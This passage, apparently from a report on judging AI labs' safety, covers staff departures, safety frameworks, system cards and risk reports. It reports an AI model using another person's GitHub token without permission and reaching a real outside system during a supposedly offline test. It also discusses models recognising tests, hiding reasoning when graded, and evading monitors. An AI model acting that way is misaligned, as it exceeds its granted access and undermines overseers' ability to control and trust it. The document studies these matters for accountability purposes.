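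Some of Coxon's colleagues went further than the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern was greater among more senior employees, and that researchers' methods could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

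### How much one exit should change an estimate

A safety team of 40 people with turnover of 15% a year loses six people in an ordinary year, or one every two months. If each departure made the news, the team would appear to be collapsing.

The example is invented, but 15% is a plausible rate. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for at least two years and OpenAI kept 67%. These figures imply that about 11% of staff leave Anthropic each year and 18% leave OpenAI. They cover all employees, and safety staff may leave at different rates.

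A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the lab has serious hidden safety trouble, divided by the chance of seeing it if the lab doesn't. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of such trouble at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and that trouble would raise the team's annual turnover to 22.5%, or nine people.

The reader then hears that a particular researcher has left without explanation. The chance of that was 22.5% if the lab had safety trouble and 15% if it didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The odds of trouble rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which raises the estimate from 10% to about 14%.

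| Illustrative evidence over one year | Chance with trouble | Chance without | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one person left | Nearly 100% | 99.8% | 1.0 | 10% |
| A particular person left, unexplained | 22.5% | 15% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Exactly six people left | 8.6% | 17.4% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Exactly 12 people left | 7.5% | 0.77% | 9.8 | 52% |
| A leaver made a specific claim at personal cost | 20% | 1% | 20 | 69% |

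The probabilities for the specific claim are guesses, while the other probabilities follow from the turnover rates. A count of departures means little without the size of the team. Six departures should slightly reassure a reader who knows that the team has 40 members, but they would be alarming if it had only 12.

The cluster of 12 exits is strong evidence only if people decided to leave independently. If a popular manager founded a company and took five colleagues along, the 12 exits would be closer to seven independent decisions. A ratio of 3 might then be fairer, and the estimate would rise to 25%.

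A specific claim can be strong evidence because other people can check it. An employee at any lab might say that AI is dangerous, whether or not that lab is careless. But someone who says that managers cancelled a named test risks a lawsuit and their reputation if the claim is false. If they gave up money to say it, some selfish motives are less likely, though they may still be mistaken.

### The real cases on the same scale

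Sutskever's exit was weak evidence on its own, but he was one of several people who left OpenAI around the same time. Kokotajlo told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term dangers of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16 within months. If Kokotajlo's count is roughly right, the drop is too large to be ordinary turnover, since a group of 30 would lose only five or six people in a full year at a turnover rate of 18%. But the count came from one critic, and not every exit was a protest, since OpenAI had dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks that spring.

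Leike also made the specific claim that his team had struggled to get computing power, which Kahn's sources later supported. Of the public departures discussed here, Leike's gave outsiders the best warning about how a lab was treating its safety staff.

Sharma's letter should change an estimate of Anthropic's safety much less, because it named no decision that anybody could check.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would in future. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that Anthropic was hiding a failure.

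Even the length of Coxon's time at Anthropic is disputed. According to one press report, he joined in July, and some critics say he stayed only six weeks. This hardly affects his argument about the race between labs, but a short stay would have limited how much he could see of Anthropic's safety work.

Hubinger's statement deserves more weight, since he runs the work in question and still had a job to lose. His most informative claim was that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence. His extinction estimate is less informative about Anthropic in particular, because in a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of losing control of AI, with consequences as bad as extinction, at 10%.

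The supportive posts after Coxon's showed that the worry was common inside the labs. Zvi Mowshowitz called the reaction a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already believed once others have made it safer to speak. But the posts shouldn't each be counted as separate evidence, because many of the people who wrote them were probably reacting to the same public facts, especially the summer's break-ins.

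Public attention is an even worse measure. By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, while Leike's, which made the easiest of the three complaints to check, had reached 6 million and Sharma's about 1 million.

### Why worried staff stay quiet, or stay

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and that the agreement barred anyone who signed from mentioning it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within days, the company released most former employees from the promise.

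Silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is weak evidence that they were content. Any rise in public criticism after that may be partly because former staff were freer to speak, which makes it harder to compare years.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts. Six of the 13, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, withheld their names. The next month, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included similar bans, and said Anthropic wouldn't enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

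Owning shares can keep employees quiet even if no contract forbids them to speak. An employee whose savings are mostly in a lab's stock loses money if a warning lowers its price. Employees may also wait for their next batch of shares before leaving, so a departure can come months after the decision that caused it. Anthropic's listing may now have the opposite effect, because once staff can sell their shares freely, more of them will be able to afford to leave, and some will leave for reasons unrelated to safety.

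Competitors' offers make resignations harder to interpret. In June 2025, Altman claimed that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses as high as $100 million. A researcher who accepts such an offer may also have been worried about safety, but outsiders can't separate the two motives. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, so a competitor had reason to welcome his criticism, whether or not it was fair.

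Some of the most worried people don't leave. According to Marks, developers keep building partly because they fear that less responsible competitors would get ahead if they stopped. Similarly, a safety researcher may stay because a replacement might care less about safety. Low turnover could therefore mean that staff trust their managers or that they are too alarmed to leave. Outsiders also can't learn anything from a team's turnover once the lab closes the team, as OpenAI did with Superalignment.

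Staff might be able to express concern without quitting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026) describes a plan to authorise a class of shares for employees other than the co-founders after the company completes its offering. The shares would carry votes on certain limited matters but no claim on profits. If Anthropic published the results of those votes, outsiders would learn something about the views of staff who stayed.

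### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

California's SB 53 protects lab employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Labs may not punish them for reporting a danger, or use contracts to stop them from reporting it, if the employees reasonably believe either that the lab has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.

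Staff can report safety concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that reduced the number of people the law protects. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties may not be covered, even if they are the first to notice a model behaving strangely. Contractors are not covered. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected crime or regulatory violation, but a lab can take a dangerous risk without breaking any law.

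Broad protection for public disclosures could let an employee reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets in the name of safety. That risk is a better reason to restrict where employees can send reports than to exclude most engineers from protection, because an attorney general can receive a secret as safely from a pretraining researcher as from a safety tester.

SB 53's employee protections fit Coxon's resignation poorly. He had worked on pretraining, he took his concerns to X, and he was complaining about a race that the law permits. Even if the law had defined protected employees more broadly, it wouldn't have covered posts to the general public.

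US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and stop companies from making people sign away their rights. The EU's whistleblower rules already go further than California's in some ways. They have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they protect contractors, former workers and, in some circumstances, people who go public.

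These protections mostly help regulators. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of reports from protected employees. Like the state's summary of incidents, it probably won't reveal which labs the reports are about.

### A record of departures

This evidence most helps the case for compulsory checks. Leike's claim was specific, but the public had to wait for a journalist to find anonymous sources to support it. An auditor could have checked it in OpenAI's computing logs and interviewed worried employees before they felt they had to resign.

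Supporters of disclosure can point to how much outsiders learned after OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism, a change that did the company little harm. Sceptics can fairly reply that neither Leike's statement nor Sharma's warned that agents might escape from a test and attack another company. An outsider who had read both would still have been surprised by the events of July 2026.

Outsiders would need regular figures on the number and turnover of safety staff to learn more from departures. American listed companies must describe their workforce in annual reports where it is material to the business, but no rule specifically requires them to publish these figures. SB 53 doesn't require them either. Outsiders therefore rely on headcounts that former employees such as Kokotajlo give from memory.

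Each lab could publish a short table every year showing how many safety staff it had at the start, how many joined, resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other teams, and how many remained at the end. The lab should use the same definition of safety staff each year and disclose whether anyone who left had signed a promise not to criticise the company. A lab that reported only resignations could hide a cut by moving safety staff to product teams.

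The table should also give turnover among the lab's other researchers. If 30% of safety staff left in a year when 28% of other researchers did, competitors' pay offers would be a likely explanation. If only 12% of other researchers left, outsiders would have good reason to ask what was happening on the safety team.

One year of departures would rarely be enough to reveal hidden trouble. In the invented team of 40, hidden trouble raises the expected number of departures from six to nine a year, but a healthy team would lose nine or more people about one year in seven. Over three years, the expected totals would be 18 for a healthy team and 27 for a troubled one, and a healthy team would lose 27 or more people only about one time in 50.

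## Published safety frameworks: whether broken promises can be seen

Jan Leike's complaint about computing power was easier to judge because outsiders could compare it with a written promise from OpenAI. Labs make many more written promises in their safety frameworks. Outsiders can compare each framework with what the lab does and with earlier versions of the framework.

### One danger followed through

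METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the basic idea, using biological weapons as an example. A developer would test whether its model could help someone make one. If it could, the developer would need safeguards that reliably kept that help from users, and security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model. It shouldn't use the model, even internally, without those safeguards, and if its security was too weak, it should stop developing models with such abilities until the security improved.

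Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, among other dangers. A model reaches the first threshold for these weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use them.

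Under that version, Anthropic first checked whether a new model was much more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If so, it ran a full set of tests. Unless Anthropic could show that the model was well below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

Anthropic then had to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The model's protections had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and its security had to stop criminals and other attackers without government backing. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

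Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. When explaining its later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it still didn't know whether its models had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

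### From voluntary promise to legal duty

OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that have published one.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

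The law lets developers change their frameworks if they explain why within 30 days, so a lab breaks the law if it ignores a promise that is still in force, but not if it withdraws the promise first.

Outsiders also need to know which document is legally binding. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. If the company broke a promise in the better-known policy, it might not have violated SB 53.

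### When Anthropic said it would stop

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with its safety procedures. It dropped that general commitment on 24 February 2026, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pause if a model in training is at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, until that security is in place | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
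| Released models | Replace with a weaker model if adequate safeguards aren't possible in time | No general promise to withdraw |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at the highest threshold for automated AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public explanation | Summaries of tests and safeguards when a model is released | A risk report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

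Under the new version, Anthropic will delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do the work of a top research team or greatly speed it up. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

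That leaves out the case in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic thinks this case is likely enough to prepare for, but it has not promised to stop if it happens. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but that doesn't commit it to pausing, so outsiders couldn't say it had broken a promise if it carried on.

A careful reader could have seen the change in version 3.0 coming. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version, published in October 2024, broadened this exception to let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. By version 2.2, the exception was in footnote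 17. Version 3.0 moved the same reasoning into the introduction, 16 months after the exception was broadened.

Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. By version 2.2 of its framework, it promised only to prepare internal procedures for one and to "set expectations with internal stakeholders". For outsiders worried about commercial pressure, this change was probably a better warning sign than anything in the sections on weapons. The computing commitments in Anthropic's prospectus would now make a long pause extremely expensive.

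Some changes closely followed a missed target. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, eight days before announcing that it was applying ASL-3, Anthropic made that standard easier to meet by no longer requiring security against theft by employees with access to its models' weights. It argued, perhaps rightly, that its weapons threshold concerned large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from users defeating the safeguards than from theft by a few employees.

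Anthropic deserves credit for making these comparisons possible. It keeps every version online, logs its changes, and provides copies of several smaller revisions with the edits marked. It offers no marked copy of version 3.0, where readers most needed one. A marked copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to follow, but a list of withdrawn promises would have been short and useful.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' reply

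Anthropic argued that if one careful lab paused, it could make the world less safe, because the least careful labs would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported.

The company's announcement gave three more specific reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so crossing one didn't persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards needed for later models might be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

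Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also put pressure on Anthropic's staff to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring it crossed could force a costly pause. Removing that penalty may lead the company to assess risks more honestly.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is the fullest reply from a critic. Mowshowitz accepts that admitting the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later. But he argues that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on, and that this will make future promises harder to trust.

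His best evidence is what Anthropic's staff used to say about the policy. Evan Hubinger once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted it hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of Anthropic, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since replied that he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

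The published text supports both sides. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it included the exception for competitors. But a company gains trust when it lets its senior staff describe a promise as firm, so it can't fairly rely on a footnote later.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they value the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that other labs will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. They point out that Anthropic could have made less burdensome binding commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

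Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. At least one revision made the policy stricter. Since April, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers have needed its approval.

### The sentence OpenAI called ambiguous

OpenAI rates its models for several dangers, including cyberattacks, under its Preparedness Framework. In November 2025, it rated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below the "High" level for cybersecurity but expected models to reach that level soon. The model's successor GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

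The framework doesn't allow OpenAI to release a High model without safeguards. *Fortune* (2026) reported that the company had used safety training, automated monitoring, and a programme that limited advanced features to trusted users. These measures mostly guard against people misusing the model.

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework also required protection against the model itself behaving badly, for example by deceiving its developers or hiding what it could do, and that this protection was missing. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

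OpenAI replied that it needed those extra safeguards only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had given this interpretation in the report it released with the model. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this. By accepting incomplete evidence, it was much less cautious about autonomy than about cyber capability, where it assumed the worst without proof. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks on its own.

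Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Neither group is neutral. OpenAI subpoenaed both in 2025 during its legal fight with Elon Musk. Still, anyone can check their argument against the published text.

There was no official finding when Nolan reported the dispute, and California's attorney general wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. If state lawyers had looked into the complaint and rejected it, the public might never have known.

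The Midas Project's strongest argument was that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. A company that interprets its own rule on the day it benefits from doing so will look as if it is making an excuse, even if the interpretation is right. SB 53's 30-day requirement doesn't help much here, because OpenAI said it was only explaining what the framework had always meant.

The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's list of safeguards with the rule and the rating, and see that one kind was missing. But it couldn't inspect OpenAI's systems, so if OpenAI had claimed to have the missing safeguards, the group couldn't have checked the claim.

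### Changes at other labs, and outside scores

OpenAI had loosened its framework in April 2025. It allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, an exception similar to Anthropic's. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

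In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. It missed the deadline and published the finished framework in August. This was the easiest kind of broken promise to see, because xAI had promised a public document by a set date.

Several groups now grade the labs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

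Another assessment that month, by Lily Stelling and colleagues, looked only at frameworks and scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older, safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was that companies didn't specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

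The index also uses some test results and a survey of companies, but both assessments depend heavily on what the labs write. A lab may therefore lose marks for deleting a promise it doesn't expect to keep, but keep them if it leaves the promise in place and ignores it. The grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than three months after getting its C+.

A better index would give each promise two scores, one for its strength and one for the evidence that the lab kept it. For many promises, the second score would have to be "unknown", and readers would benefit from seeing how many.

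### Pressure, knowledge or bad drafting

A lab may weaken a promise because keeping it has become too expensive, because the lab has learned something, or because the promise was badly written. Labs have an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that they learned something.

Anthropic found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. On 10 February 2026, it said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. Crossing that threshold would have obliged it to publish a detailed case that it had controlled the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework replaced the threshold with a much higher one. The timing looks convenient, but Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, and that report served some of the same purpose.

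New knowledge is a weaker explanation for the rest of the rewrite. Anthropic cited a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND to show that one company couldn't meet the highest security standards alone. Version 2.2 had already cited that report, but described the required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Competition wasn't new either. METR's original proposal had suggested an exception for labs whose competitors rushed ahead, and Anthropic chose a much narrower one.

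Anthropic's first policy was probably badly drafted, and competition probably shaped how the company revised it. Anthropic had promised something it was unlikely to do. It could have replaced the promise with smaller binding ones, such as the staffing minimum that Williams and Freund suggest, but it mostly chose reports and goals that wouldn't slow it down. In its own case, OpenAI blamed the drafting, calling the wording ambiguous.

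Internal documents could test these explanations. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, says he began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it appeared. Drafts from that time would count against the idea that the company was reacting to one troublesome model, though not against commercial motives in general. If OpenAI's safety advisers had written down their reading of the disputed sentence before seeing any results for GPT-5.3-Codex, it would be much more believable.

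Engineers' estimates of a safeguard's cost and the delay it would cause would reveal even more about why a lab dropped the requirement. If the engineers had concluded that the safeguard wouldn't work however much the lab spent, the lab had learned that the requirement was impractical. If managers removed the requirement after hearing that the safeguard would work but delay a release by six months, the likely cause was pressure. PG&E's budget papers settled a similar question, but only after investigators obtained them.

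Without those papers, outsiders can look at whether a lab's changes make its rules stricter or looser. New knowledge should lead to some of each. If nearly every revision makes the next release easier, pressure is a more likely cause than new knowledge. Anthropic's record is mixed. It added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and strengthened outside review in 2026, but it loosened most of the rules that could have stopped it from training or releasing a model.

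Legislators could make broken promises easier to see by requiring a lab to judge each model by the framework in force when its training began. A lab could still relax its rules, but only for later models. The lab would also have to publish its interpretation of any unclear rule before testing the model. Illinois will need something similar by 2028, when auditors start checking whether labs follow their frameworks. Otherwise, an auditor chosen by the lab will have to decide what an ambiguous sentence means, relying mainly on the lab's own explanation.

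## System cards and risk reports: what they reveal and omit

Labs use system cards and risk reports to publish the results of the tests they promised in their frameworks. These documents are the closest thing outsiders have to an inspector's report on a model, but the lab does most of the inspecting itself and writes the report.

### One card followed through

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Newer models have replaced it, but its *System Card* (2026) is a useful example because later documents let outsiders check parts of the card.

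Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could do dangerous things, such as help make biological weapons, break into computers or automate AI research. The model did so well on most of the automated research tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to show it was below the company's threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

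Anthropic also reported that when its staff tried the model on real work, it sometimes broke rules to finish a job. In one case, it didn't have permission to use the code-sharing site GitHub, so it found and used somebody else's access token.

The card also covered safeguards, including how reliably the model refused dangerous requests and whether instructions hidden in a web page could hijack it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also had early access. It saw no flagrant misconduct but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often said it might be in a test. Anthropic then released the model with its ASL-3 safeguards.

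Seven months later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained access to a real outside system in January, during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to have no internet connection. The company did not notice until August, when staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million and found no other cases as serious as the four it knew about.

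The system card left out the model's worst known misconduct because Anthropic hadn't found it yet, so a stricter rule about what to publish wouldn't have helped.

Cards published since then have the same main parts, but the release decision can be more complicated. In September, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

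Outside testing can also be narrower than it sounds. For the Claude Opus 5.5 card, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access and used five tasks. METR wasn't paid, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR examined only whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. It didn't assess whether the model behaved well or whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, so METR's name in the card isn't a general endorsement.

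### Bad news that older companies kept inside

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) rates its alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Alignment risk is the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer didn't intend.

Boeing published nothing like that about the 737 MAX. Its test pilot's "catastrophic" simulator result stayed private until after the crashes. The nearest equivalent was a bulletin it sent airlines in November 2018, after the Lion Air crash. The bulletin warned that a false sensor reading could push the plane's nose down, but didn't name the software responsible. BP's warning that someone would probably be killed at its Texas City refinery was in an internal plan.

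PG&E came closest when it called the risk of failure on a section of Line 132 "unacceptably high", but it was asking for money to replace the pipe.

The labs deserve some credit for publishing findings that the older companies would have kept to themselves. Unlike Boeing, though, they can also attract customers by publishing some warnings. A warning that a model is good at finding security flaws may alarm the public, but it also shows customers that the model is powerful. Evidence that a model disobeys its users has no such appeal, so publishing it is a better sign of candour.

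### The company picks the tests and the words

Labs can describe a test without giving its result. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google did this repeatedly in its system card for Gemini 3 Pro, and that Anthropic's 150-page card also did it several times. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. Readers can't assess results that a lab withholds, though a card's length isn't a good measure of its honesty.

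The tools used to test models can also be unreliable. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6 because staff were short of time. A badly behaved model could have used that access to interfere with its own tests. Anthropic also uses Claude models to help grade the behaviour of other Claude models, which may have the same blind spots.

A one-word change in a risk rating can matter. Anthropic (2026) first published the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 with their alignment risk rated "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. It corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the "very low" rating for Fable 5. Three weeks later, the company's risk report raised the rating for danger from misaligned models to "low".

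These ratings don't necessarily conflict, because the risk report also covered a model that Anthropic used only internally. But someone who read only the cards would have missed the increase. Anthropic does list its corrections at the front of each card, where readers can see them.

It's also hard to compare one card with the next. Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 with earlier Sonnets, but compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, a more capable model from a different line. Labs also drop tests that have become too easy, which is sensible, but outsiders who want to know whether models are getting safer may then have no new result to compare with last year's.

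Some system cards have come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a basic report by the time they release a new frontier model. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law lets them choose which tests to run.

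A system card published at release also comes too late for some dangers. A lab may use a powerful model internally for months, and it may never write a card if it never sells the model. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of single models at public release.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford University researchers have measured the labs' openness since 2023. They give each company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover how the company built its model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), was published in December 2025 and scores 13 companies.

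| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 41 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the accompanying paper, rounds the last figure to 40. It finds that companies are especially secretive about their training data and computing power. IBM came first with 95 points and the software company Writer second with 72, according to Aigazine. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, Stanford HAI reported.

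The 17-point drop in the average score exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them stricter. They also added companies, including xAI and the image-generation firm Midjourney, which scored 14 each. Without those two, the average would have been about 46, so they account for less than a third of the drop. The rest comes from stricter marking, two other newly added companies and real reductions in what companies published.

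The index is also a poor guide to danger. IBM doesn't build the most capable models, and a company can earn points for describing its training data without publishing anything about whether its models deceive people. Still, the index gives reason to doubt that openness will grow by itself. The gains of 2024 may have depended on what each company found convenient that year.

### Risk reports

Unlike a system card, a risk report covers a company's models up to a set date, including some it hasn't released.

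*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it in October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

Anthropic's next such report, on Opus 4.6, came out five days after the model. METR (2026) read an unredacted copy and found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in places. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's first company-wide report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research. Anthropic prepared revised text both times, so outside review was already improving the documents.

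Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August covers models up to 15 July and runs to 186 pages. Its argument about misaligned models has several layers:

1. The models are unlikely to be good at doing serious harm in secret.
2. The misbehaviour that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to cause much damage.
3. A severe hidden fault affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and one that appears only in certain situations is unlikely to do great harm.
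4. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other barriers would probably stop it. Anthropic is less confident here about a hidden fault affecting everything the model does, which it considers only "somewhat likely" to be contained.

The layers are supposed to back each other up, but they can share a weakness. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could make the first three layers look stronger than they are. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility of dangerous abilities appearing suddenly as models grow.

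The report contains a lot of bad news. A cybersecurity blogger's guide to it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights an eleven-month gap in one of the automated filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its rating of the danger from such weapons. It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

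Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other lapses and credits Anthropic with revealing alarming things it "did not have to disclose". In one case, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic let its training process grade the models' written reasoning. This is dangerous because a model penalized for writing bad thoughts may learn to stop writing them without learning to stop acting on them. Researchers would then lose one of their best ways to spot trouble.

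### METR's October review

METR published its review of the misalignment argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR didn't change any conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

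The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe on their own. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards.

METR's agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because it rests mainly on the model's limited capabilities. An assessment of current risk can be correct even if the safeguards would not stop a more capable model. Anthropic has released more capable models since July, and each one weakens the main reason for METR's agreement unless the safeguards improve too.

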